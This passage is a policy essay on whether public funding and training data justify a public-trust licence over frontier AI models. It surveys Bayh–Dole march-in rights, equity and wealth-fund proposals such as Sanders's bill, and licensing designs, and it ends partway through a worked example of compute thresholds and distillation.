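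Some of the public money was Canadian. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio described an attention mechanism, which lets a translation program focus on the most relevant words in a sentence. They thanked Canadian research funders and public computing centres.

Public and private money both funded work on datasets and chips. The creators of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that helped show how well neural networks could work, acknowledged a grant from the US National Science Foundation and others from companies such as Google and Microsoft. In the early 2000s, Stanford researchers used money from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and from chip makers to write Brook, a language for doing general calculations on graphics chips. One of them, Ian Buck, went on to lead similar work at Nvidia, whose chips many AI developers now use.

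DARPA also funded the network that grew into the internet. The World Wide Web came from CERN, a physics laboratory funded by European governments. In 1993, CERN gave up its rights to the web software so that anyone could use it.

Companies financed most of the later steps. In 2017 eight researchers working at Google designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Their paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, names no public funder, although it builds on the attention mechanism that Canada had helped pay for. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on a computing cluster provided by Microsoft.

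There is no good way to divide the credit. Frontier models could not exist in their present form without backpropagation, but everyone had access to backpropagation for more than thirty years before anyone built GPT-3.

### Bayh–Dole and the right to march in

The US Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 attaches conditions to inventions that taxpayers helped pay for. Before the act, the federal government usually owned the patents on such inventions and licensed fewer than 5 percent of them to companies, according to *Despite Trump Cabinet member's claim, taxpayer-funded science pays dividends* (Liotta, 2026). The act let universities and companies keep the patents so that they would have a reason to develop the inventions.

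In return, the government may use each invention without paying a royalty. It may also "march in", which means making the owner share the invention with someone else. The U.S. Code's *March-in rights* gives four grounds for this:

- The owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use.
- The owner and its licensees are not meeting a health or safety need.
- They are not meeting a federal requirement for public use.
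- They have broken the rules on manufacturing in the United States.

The procedure is slow:

1. The agency that funded the research learns of a possible ground, perhaps from a petition, which anyone may send. It notifies the patent owner and may consult it informally. The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) gave the agency 60 days after receiving the owner's comments to open a proceeding or drop the matter.
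2. To open a proceeding, the agency sends a written notice with its reasons. In 2002 the Code of Federal Regulations gave the owner 30 days to object, and an official had to investigate any genuine dispute about the facts.
3. The head of the agency decides. Under the current rules in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, the proceeding ends if the decision takes more than 90 days from the end of fact-finding or oral argument, whichever is later.
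4. If the agency marches in, it tells the owner to license the invention to a suitable applicant on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself.
5. The owner has 60 days to challenge the decision in the US Court of Federal Claims. If the agency relied on lack of practical use or on public-use requirements, it must wait until the appeals are over.

No agency has ever completed these steps. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) counts about a dozen petitions since 1980, all unsuccessful and most about the price of drugs or other medical technology. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug whose patents came from federally funded research at the University of California. The drug could cost an uninsured patient $178,000 a year. In 2023 the health department refused to march in because patients could already get the drug. It also doubted that the lengthy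 procedure would lower the price before the patents expired.

The petitioners argued that an extreme price does not meet the Act's definition of practical application, which requires an invention's benefits to be available "on reasonable terms". Opponents reply that Congress never meant the Act to control prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024). In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the rules under the Act, published draft guidance that let agencies consider price. About 91 percent of the public comments supported it, but every university that commented opposed it. As of December 2025, the institute had no timetable for finishing the guidance.

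The Trump administration seems less interested in using march-in to lower prices, according to Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026), but it has threatened to use the power in another way. Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* describes an August 2025 letter in which the Commerce Department accused Harvard of failing to disclose inventions on time, to favour American industry and to put inventions to practical use. The letter also announced a march-in process. The administration was in several other disputes with Harvard at the time, so the letter may have been a way to put pressure on the university, much like the early review of ABC's licences.

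### Why the Act would rarely reach a frontier model

The U.S. Code limits Bayh–Dole to inventions that are or may be patentable and to new plant varieties. Model weights probably don't qualify, and a developer that keeps its weights secret has no patent on them for an agency to license.

The Act also covers an invention only if someone conceived it, or first made it work, while doing research under a federal funding agreement. Google's engineers designed the transformer as part of their jobs, so the Act does not cover the company's patent on it, even though earlier public research made the design possible. Any patent from the 1980s would have expired long ago, leaving everyone free to use the invention.

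Developers can also arrange their work to stay outside the Act. National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison* advises companies to develop their most important inventions with non-federal money before using federal funds for other purposes.

The Act could still apply to part of a frontier model. Between 2000 and 2024, American inventors applied for more than 13,000 computing patents that disclosed federal support. If a developer had an exclusive licence to use a university's patented training method, an agency with grounds to march in could make it license the method to a rival. That licence would cover only the method, so the rival would still need its own weights, chips and data, and perhaps licences for other patents. Drugs present the same problem on a smaller scale. A study of 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022, cited by GAO, found only 18 whose patents all disclosed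 federal funding.

Even where march-in applies, it lets more people use an invention and doesn't stop the original owner from using it. The licence that supporters of a public trust want would instead set conditions on development. An agency worried about a dangerous model would be unlikely to use march-in, because doing so could help another company build one.

Under a less famous part of the Act, a university or company can keep its patent rights only if it discloses the invention to the funding agency and claims the rights on time. The government can therefore attach conditions to ownership itself, but under the Act the recipient accepts those conditions when it takes the money.

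### Mazzucato's argument for sharing the reward

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, thinks taxpayers deserve more than Bayh–Dole gives them. *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) argues that governments take risks in innovation as well as correcting market failures. Public agencies often pay for research when success is too uncertain or distant for private investors, who arrive once the technology looks promising. The internet, satellite navigation and touchscreens all had public backing before Apple combined them in the iPhone. Because the state takes an investor's risk, Mazzucato argues, it should receive some of the reward, which it could use to cover its losses and finance new research.

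She compares two companies that the US Department of Energy supported in 2009 and 2010. It guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel maker, and lent $465 million to Tesla. Solyndra went bankrupt, and taxpayers bore most of the loss. Tesla repaid its loan early, but its shareholders kept nearly all the gain.

If a government lends $100 million to each of ten companies and three repay nothing, the other seven must each repay about $143 million for the government to break even. Few borrowers would agree to that, but a royalty or a small share in one very successful company could cover the loss.

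The argument works better for loans to particular companies than for the research behind AI. A lender hopes to get its money back, but a government that funds basic research hopes for knowledge, which the Office of Naval Research got from the 1986 paper it paid for. It is also much harder to work out what today's developers would owe for that paper than what Tesla might have owed for its loan, because thousands of people with many different funders contributed between the paper and today's models.

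Mazzucato's argument doesn't make companies trustees, either. An investor who shares a restaurant's financial risk can expect a share of its profits, but that alone would not entitle him to close it.

### Have taxpayers already had their return?

In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that taxpayers got no return on the university research they funded. He proposed that the government take up to half of the royalties from the resulting patents. Liotta, a chemist at Emory University who helped develop early HIV drugs, replied that taxpayers already get an extraordinary return through new medicines, companies and jobs.

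Liotta's reply fits the usual economic case for funding basic research. The benefits of basic research spread so widely that no private investor could collect enough of them to justify the cost, so governments pay for it. If the benefits do spread widely, the spending has achieved its purpose. Successful companies also pay taxes, and so do their employees and shareholders.

Mazzucato answers that large companies are good at avoiding tax. Even without avoidance, a developer that still makes a loss pays little or no tax on profits, and an American company may pay very little to Canada, whose taxpayers helped finance the attention mechanism. These are good reasons to improve the tax system, but they don't show that developers owe a special debt, because the public loses revenue in the same way when any other company, such as a café chain, avoids tax.

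The other main reply is that governments made their grants without asking for a share. Chan and Tierney (2026), in *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal*, think a carefully designed royalty could have benefits but report the objection that Lutnick's plan would upset expectations settled since 1980. Opponents of the march-in guidance warned, in public comments that GAO reviewed, that even a small perceived risk of intervention could discourage investors. Allen (2026), in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, calls managing federal research like a government venture fund a "profoundly bad idea."

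Many of these critics have money at stake, and their predictions are untested because no agency has exercised march-in rights. The fairness objection doesn't depend on those predictions. If a professor gives a free public lecture and someone in the audience later makes a fortune from it, she can't send him a bill. Charging developers now for research done in 1986 would be similar, and many of them did not exist then.

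This objection rules out only claims based on old grants. Nobody promised developers that AI would never face new taxes or safety rules. Congress can regulate what they do next if it has a good enough reason, but the old grants aren't a good enough reason.

### Conditions on new support

Governments now help developers in ways that let them ask for something in return. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Virginia exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax if companies meet targets for investment and jobs. India supports domestic developers with public money and computing power, and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, according to *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026).

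Kalash wants the public to get something back for such help. He suggests cheap computing for universities and start-ups, access for researchers, and safety testing. Developers might also have to keep public services running if they fail financially, and deposit safety documents or essential parts of a model with a third party.

Such terms avoid the unfairness of a retrospective charge because a developer knows them in advance and can refuse the support. For example, when the United States began offering grants for chip factories in 2023, it told companies seeking more than $150 million that they would have to share some of any unexpectedly high returns. Such terms would be just as fair to a developer whose model used no public data or research.

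The case for demanding something extra from a developer is strongest when the government provides money, land, power or computing for less than the developer would otherwise pay. A purchase at a fair price is not a subsidy. If the Pentagon buys a chatbot on those terms, it can specify what it is buying, but the public gains no claim on the developer's other products. Permission to export chips is not a subsidy either.

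Developers that don't need public support can avoid the conditions attached to it. A $200 million contract is less than 0.05% of the $518 billion that Anthropic has reportedly committed to computing. A government could demand more in return for scarce electricity, but a developer might build elsewhere. Binding every frontier developer would require a law that applies whether or not they take public support.

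Governments could also use the old research themselves. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) proposes publicly run AI models, partly so that public research funding benefits the public instead of private companies. A public model might be ignored if it couldn't compete with private ones, but governments could build one without taking anything from a developer.

### What research adds to the claim from data

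The history of public funding adds little to the public's claim based on training data. It does give the public a collective stake, since taxpayers funded the research together, while most web text belongs to particular authors. But many of those authors never agreed to let developers use their work, and the governments that funded neural networks and the web generally wanted other people to build on the results.

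Combining the public-funding claim with authors' complaints about copying doesn't fix the problems with either. A complaint about copying doesn't give taxpayers a right to control the model, and public spending on research doesn't show that anyone wronged the authors. The history of publicly funded research is a reason to keep funding open research, and perhaps to tax the industry that profits from it, but it provides almost no support for holding existing models in trust.

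## Does a public claim justify a licence, or only a payment or a share?

If the public has some claim on frontier models, money would usually satisfy it. But supporters of licensing want the state to be able to stop a developer from training or releasing a model. The danger a model poses justifies that power better than the public's contribution to the model does.

### What each remedy gives the public

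Governments could respond to a public claim by charging developers, taking shares in them, running a public model or requiring a licence. Voting and non-voting shares appear separately below.

| Remedy | Money for the public | Power over private developers |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty or tax | A part of revenue or profits | None, beyond making some activities dearer |
| Non-voting shares | Dividends and any rise in value | None |
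| Voting shares | The same | A say in each company's decisions |
| Publicly run AI | Usually a cost | None, beyond competing with them |
| Licence | A fee, unless the law demands more | Authority to forbid training or release |

### Why a claim to income is not a claim to control

A developer may owe a writer the value of the work it used in a model, and perhaps a penalty, but that debt doesn't entitle her to decide who may use the model. Roman law had a similar rule for stolen timber. If a man's timber had been built into someone else's house, he could not remove it while the house stood. He could sue for twice its value, but he had no say over who lived there.

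A supporter of the public-trust argument could reply that some things, such as a harbour, should not be for sale at any price. But people whose writing trained a model still have their writing, unlike people who lose a harbour and can no longer sail there.

Shareholders get votes as well as income because they are paid last if a company fails and need some way to protect their money from bad managers. If the public held votes for this reason, it should use them to raise profits, which might mean releasing a model sooner.

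Governments can also have control without income. In 2025 the federal government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some of the company's decisions, as CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports. The US Senate campaign page *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026) proposes that the public appoint or elect just over half of the directors of every frontier developer, without owning any shares.

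### The Sanders plan

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both income and votes. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It describes AI as "a public resource" that gets its economic value from "humanity's collective intelligence". It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

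Each company would then issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of the total. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100. The government would take half of every class of share, so a founder who held 60% of the votes through special shares would be left with 30%. The government would also get matching shares whenever the company issued more.

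A seven-member commission would vote these shares on citizens' behalf. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent. The commission would put as many representatives on each board as its shares allowed. Those representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even at other shareholders' expense. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block most shareholder proposals but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own.

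According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, and distributing 5% of it a year would give each American more than $1,000. It is unclear where that $350 billion a year in cash would come from, because the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, and companies that make losses or reinvest their profits seldom pay dividends.

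Sanders cites the funds that Norway and Alaska built from oil. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, reports the Cato Institute's objection that those governments already owned the oil, whereas Sanders's fund would take shares from private companies. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, but that is the point in dispute, since most of the writing used to train AI belongs to particular people. His answer is even less convincing for a company that makes robots or rents out data centres.

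Even if AI is a public resource, that supports giving the public a share of the wealth, but not the votes. Sanders gave a separate reason for the votes when he introduced the bill, saying that AI threatens jobs, privacy and mental health, and that Americans must be able to "slow it down". That reason would apply equally to a model trained without anyone's books or songs.

Voting shares are a clumsy way to slow AI down. A developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use and sold very little could stay below the $200 million threshold. If the commission made every developer delay its next model, it might also break the bill's ban on coordinating competitors' conduct. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban, because the representatives on every board would have the same goals. A licensing law could openly impose the same delay on all developers.

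Sanders also backs the Ban Superintelligence Act, under which a new federal department would license advanced AI development, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. His wealth-fund bill does not include licensing, so he seems to treat sharing AI wealth and licensing AI development as separate tasks. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said in June that the fund was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victory in November improved its chances, but President Trump could still veto it.

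### Smaller stakes without votes

Sam Altman has proposed a much smaller transfer. Hill and Menke report in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that under his plan Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each give the federal government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion in total. They object that the government would gradually use up the money, and they want a permanent fund like Norway's.

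Kalash suggests that governments take small non-voting stakes in developers that benefit from public support. A separate fund would hold the stakes, so that no ministry both owned part of a company and regulated it. The fund would either have no board seats or fill them with independent directors whose role was narrow and financial. He warns that without these limits, companies might welcome a public stake as political protection, because a government that owns part of a company may be reluctant to investigate it.

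The federal government has already become a shareholder in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited by CBS News, without calling any of them a public resource. It invested $8.9 billion in the chip maker Intel for about 9.9% of its shares and took no board seats, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. When TIME asked President Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might". A government needs no prior claim on a company to buy its shares at an agreed price, but it has to justify taking them by law.

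### RadicalxChange's two kinds of equity

RadicalxChange wants two groups to have a stake in AI. *Data equity* would go to the people whose work trained a model, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. They would bargain for it in groups, with binding arbitration if talks failed. *Public equity* would belong to society. A collective body would hold it rather than individuals, because when Russia gave individuals shares in state companies in the 1990s, well-connected buyers quickly acquired them cheaply.

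One form of public equity is *partial common ownership*. The developer names a price for its own model and regularly pays the public a percentage of it, but must sell the model to any buyer who offers that price. Suppose the charge is 5% a year. A developer that names $20 billion pays $1 billion a year. It could cut its annual payment to $100 million by naming $2 billion, but then it might have to sell a $20 billion model for a tenth of its value. Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer.

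RadicalxChange also describes a version that closely resembles a revocable public-trust licence. A public trust would keep the model permanently and license it to an operator that had passed a safety review. A more capable operator could take over the licence by paying the price its current holder had declared, so a holder could lose the licence without breaking any rule.

Giving control to the highest bidder makes sense for land, where that bidder is often the person who will use it best. RadicalxChange admits that the highest bidder for a frontier model may be the company that would exploit it most aggressively, which the public might want to prevent. It answers that democratic governments would first decide which uses to allow. But governments could impose the same limits without a public trust, on a developer that owned its model.

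### Bostrom's alternative to expropriation

Bostrom would also spread ownership widely, but people would have to buy their shares. He suggests that developers could issue several classes of share, all entitled to profits but with one, ten or a thousand votes per share. Countries that agreed to rules on responsible AI might get access to the classes with more votes.

He argues that this would be fairer to the world than American nationalisation, which would exclude about 95.8% of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates the coefficient at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and about 0.96 for an American state project, even if every American had an equal stake in it.

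Unlike a dividend for Americans, open investment includes foreigners. But someone too poor to buy shares gets no direct stake, however much she contributed. Bostrom acknowledges this and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for such people.

Bostrom wants to prevent something close to Sanders's plan. He would have governments promise not to impose confiscatory taxes on developers, and he suggests keeping some data centres and model weights abroad to make seizure harder. Foreign governments might also hold digital keys that would let enough of them, acting together, shut down American data centres if the US government seized a developer.

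These protections could weaken a safety licence, even though Bostrom accepts that the state may block unsafe products. An American regulator would find it harder to stop a model whose weights were in another country, and foreign governments might mistake a safety shutdown for the start of a seizure.

### A public developer

A government could provide a public AI model and leave private developers alone. Electricity shows why this might appeal. In the 1930s only about 10% of rural Americans had electric power, largely because private utilities would not serve unprofitable areas. The federal government created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which built dams and sold cheap power. But public ownership doesn't guarantee that the public will be treated well. Building the TVA's Norris Dam displaced more than 15,000 people, and Gioino notes that sharecroppers and tenant farmers received no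 compensation.

A public AI developer could offer schools and small businesses cheap access even if serving them were unprofitable. But it would have no authority over private developers, and its own models could be just as dangerous as theirs. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to operate its nuclear reactors, as a private company would.

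### Licensing without a public trust

A government can require a licence to use something it doesn't own or hold in trust. American states have a general authority, called the police power, to protect health, safety and welfare. Congress has no such general power, but it can regulate most large businesses through its authority over interstate commerce.

In the 1880s West Virginia began requiring doctors to get a certificate from its board of health. Frank Dent had practised since 1876, but the board rejected his diploma because it did not consider his medical college reputable. He kept treating patients, and a court fined him. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Justice Field, who wrote the Chicago harbour decision three years later, reasoned that few patients can judge a doctor's skill, so they have to rely on the licence.

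The state could require Dent to hold a licence because a bad doctor can kill people. He had learned medicine from others, but the decision did not depend on the public having any claim to his knowledge. The same reasoning applies to a developer that wrote all its own training data and paid for all its own research. The case for licensing the developer is stronger in one respect, because a patient chooses to see a doctor, whereas someone harmed by a pathogen that a model helped design may never have used the model.

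Justifying a licence still requires evidence that the danger is serious, that payment after harm occurs would be inadequate, and that a regulator can check for the danger in advance. Opponents can reasonably question the last point, because tests may miss what a model can do. The public-trust argument doesn't solve this problem, because knowing who wrote the training data doesn't make the tests more reliable.

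Anthropic, a leading developer, already accepts some government power based on harm. In October 2026 it circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The government would need a judge's approval each time, so the plan is weaker than a licence, which would require the developer to get permission first.

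### What the trust argument would add

A public trust would give a regulator a reason to demand cheap access for universities or a share of the profits, which safety alone would not. Opponents can reply that legislatures already impose such duties without a trust. American telephone companies, for example, pay into a fund that subsidises service in remote areas, although they own their networks outright. The trust argument might help persuade lawmakers to impose these duties on developers, but their authority to do so doesn't depend on it.

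The public-trust argument is most distinctive on renewal. If a safety regulator finds that a developer has met every condition and its model remains safe, the regulator has no good reason to refuse a new licence. Under a public trust, the developer would not be entitled to renewal, however good its record. The trustee could refuse because another operator would serve the public better, or because the public wanted to run the model itself.

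A time-limited licence would worry investors, but the effect would depend on what it covered. A five-year limit on one model might cost its developer very little, because a newer model would probably replace it sooner. A five-year limit on the company's right to develop any frontier AI would make it much harder to finance data centres that take more than five years to pay for themselves. Supporters could offer longer terms, although the history of broadcast licences suggests that long terms and routine renewals can turn a temporary permission into something close to ownership.

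A safety licence can already put the burden of proof on the applicant, as American drug law does. A trust would also require the developer to show that its control benefited the public, and might require it to open its accounts to a representative of the beneficiaries. This would make developers more accountable, but a regulator would find public benefit much harder to judge than compliance with a security standard.

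### What it could cost

A regulator responsible for both public access and safety would face conflicts between them. For example, it might have to refuse a university cheap access to a model that is unusually good at biology, despite its duty to provide access. Sanders's bill gives the commission's representatives five goals without ranking them, so they could defend almost any vote by citing the goal that suited it. Regulators often balance several aims, as supporters can point out, but Congress could tell an AI regulator to put safety first. A public trust would make this ranking harder to defend, because the beneficiaries are also entitled to the benefits.

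If the public's income depended on developers' success, a safety regulator would have a reason to go easy on them. Under Sanders's plan, a shutdown that reduced the fund's value by $1 trillion would cut the annual payment by about $150 a person, a loss voters would notice. Participants in a RadicalxChange discussion worried that a public paid to own AI might stop objecting to how companies use it. The government's stake in Intel creates a similar temptation, because an official who tightens the rules on chip sales may reduce the government's wealth. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake was worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion.

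Supporters can point out that governments already profit from the companies they regulate, since the federal corporate tax takes 21% of taxable profits. But that tax applies to companies in every industry, and nobody gets a cheque from it whose size depends on a few developers' share prices. Kalash's separation between the fund and the regulator would help if politicians who wanted a larger dividend could not pressure the regulator.

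The most serious danger is state control. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) cites Vladimir Putin's use of Russia's national wealth fund to pay for his war in Ukraine. The ABC case is a closer warning for language models, because officials used a public-interest licence to put pressure on a broadcaster whose programmes the president disliked. A trustee that could refuse to renew a licence without finding any breach would have even more power over what a chatbot told people about the government.

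Sanders would reply that a few unelected technology executives already have this kind of power. His commissioners would serve five-year terms, no more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These protections would help, but the president and congressional leaders of the same party could still choose a sympathetic majority. A safety licence limited to named dangers would give officials fewer excuses to interfere, although they might interpret a word like "security" too broadly.

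Congress could reduce these risks by passing one law to license dangerous models and another to tax developers or take shares in them. The safety regulator would receive none of the proceeds, and if a court struck down the transfer of shares, the licensing law would still stand.

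## What would a licence cover, and what would it require?

Most of the AI bills and blueprints that circulated in Washington in 2026 would require developers to test their models and report the results, but would let them train and release models without a licence. Several would also let the government halt a dangerous model. A licensing law would have to specify what needs permission, which projects are large enough to need it, who decides, and what counts as proof.

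### What would need permission

Congress could license the company, the training run, the finished model or a particular use of the model. Licensing a company would be like chartering a bank, with officials checking the company's managers and security, then supervising it for as long as it operates. This suits ongoing duties, such as guarding model weights, but officials would learn little about what the company's next model will be able to do.

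If officials must approve each training run, they can act before there are any weights to steal or use in-house, but they have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. After training, they can test the model itself and distinguish between uses. A model might be safe for a hospital's doctors to use but dangerous in the hands of anyone who can retrain it.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, proposes three kinds of licence in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, another to run a large data centre, and a third to build applications on a licensed model. Data-centre operators would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were, which would make secret training harder.

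The data-centre licence would affect far more than frontier developers. It would apply above 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, which about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform. At full speed, those chips would need more than three years to carry out 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a university with a modest cluster might need a licence even though it could not realistically train a frontier model. The application licence could affect many more businesses, though ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications very similar to ones already licensed.

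### Which projects would be large enough

Most proposals start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and large training runs need so many chips that they are hard to hide. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less of it. *Certified Safe* points out that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a widely used test.

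A threshold based on capability would fit the danger better, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it has had some training. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would also have a reason to test its models badly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests starting with a compute threshold and switching to a capability threshold once the regulator has a workable one. The rules would at first cover a developer that had trained or begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

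The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add duties as a company grows. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would have to submit to continuous outside assessment.

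A Commerce Department official could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This seems backwards, because training a dangerous model will probably take less compute each year. If a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations turned out to be very good at designing pathogens, bringing it under the Act would require new legislation.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

ControlAI wants an independent commission whose members serve staggered terms, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. Fees from developers could pay for it. The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to an official appointed by the commerce secretary. A commission is probably harder for a president to control, although the FCC's commission structure did not protect ABC.

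Regulators also need a standard of proof. Under the House of Representatives bill, a developer has done enough to reduce catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. Regulators could therefore accept more risk from a model expected to help develop new cancer drugs than from one that writes advertisements. The test does not depend on who gets the benefits, although a public trustee would have to consider that. ARI would instead set minimum safety standards and never let protection fall between reviews, however useful the models became.

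In either case, the developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, it might claim that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, break that claim down by the steps a novice would have to complete, and attach test results for each. An official who doubts the conclusion can then see which step lacks sufficient evidence.

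### *Certified Safe*, gate by gate

*Certified Safe* describes a full licensing process run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The process has five phases, and the developer needs the regulator's approval to move from one to the next.

1. **Planning.** While it is still designing the model, the developer reports how much compute it expects to use. If the figure is below 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the design has no unusual features, it needs no further approval.
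2. **Before training.** The developer describes the model's design and data, names the secure data centres it will use, and predicts how well the model will score on tests at several points during training. Its safety measures must be able to cope with a somewhat more capable model than it expects. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this before authorising training.
3. **Training.** The developer saves and tests intermediate versions of the model. If one does much better than predicted, the board can demand tighter security or pause the run. Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer agree on a list of requirements for release and a plan for testing each one.
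4. **Proving compliance.** The developer carries out the tests and argues that the model meets every requirement. The regulator gets full access to the weights and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without revealing in advance which ones. If satisfied, it issues a document that states how the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal.
5. **After release.** The developer keeps testing the model, reports incidents and admits inspectors. The regulator can suspend or revoke its approval.

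Developers have a reason to predict test scores honestly, because they must pay for security they don't need if they predict too high and risk a pause in training if they predict too low.

Most of the design comes from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. The FAA starts from standard rules and adds special conditions for unusual features. The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32, including one on the stairways between its decks. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft to check the maker's results. *Certified Safe* draws on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, for broad inspection powers and the review of safety data after a product goes on sale. Permission to train a model is closer to nuclear licensing, because reactor owners traditionally needed one permit to build a plant and another to run it.

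*Certified Safe* supports the aviation model by citing American commercial aviation's safety record: by 2024 it had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the plane in 2017 after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the approval work. Approval can make a product much safer, but only if the regulator has enough staff and independence to check what the company tells it.

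Requirements would also be much harder to write for a model than for an aircraft. The FAA can require emergency lights to work for ten minutes after a crash landing because it knows roughly how long passengers need to get out. Nobody has a comparable list of requirements for a model that can attempt almost any task, and *Certified Safe* does not offer one. It suggests that early requirements might have to be broad principles. That is reasonable when so little is known, but it also leaves officials free to reject a model for reasons that have little to do with safety.

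The approval would not need regular renewal. This makes sense for safety, because someone could find a new way to use a model that makes it more dangerous at any time. But it would suit a public trust badly, because there would be no fixed term after which the public could take the model back.

### A training run that needs approval

Suppose a new company plans to train a model with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. "Active" parameters are those the model uses for each token, since many models use only part of their network at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The total is:

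6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in practice, the company needs about 39,000 chips for three months. At $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $170 million.

The run is 20% over the threshold in *Certified Safe*, so the company must apply. It could get just below the threshold by cutting its data to 41 trillion tokens. But the threshold is meant to be flexible, and the regulator could still require approval for a model so close to it.

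In its application, the company predicts that the model will score 55 to 65 percent on a biology test a third of the way through training. The model scores 80 percent. The board now has to decide whether the data centre is secure enough for a model that may be far more capable than expected. If the board pauses the run, the idle chips will cost the company nearly $2 million a day.

After training, the company has to show that the model would not seriously help a novice make a pathogen. If the company plans to let customers retrain the model, it must also test what happens when someone retrains it to remove the safeguards. If the model fails this last test, the company can change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it without the retraining feature. The second option is quicker and might be enough, as long as nobody steals the weights.

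Other proposals would treat the same run differently. ControlAI's would require a training licence. ARI's would cover the company because it spends more than $100 million on training. The FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a report and disclose incidents, but not to undergo an audit, because it has spent less than $1 billion. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework would cover only developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. The company would not be covered, even though its model is as dangerous as an identical one from a large developer.

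### A smaller model that escapes

Suppose someone distils the finished model by having it write 10 trillion tokens of text and training a smaller model on them. If the smaller model has 20 billion parameters, its training takes 6 × (2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of what the original took.

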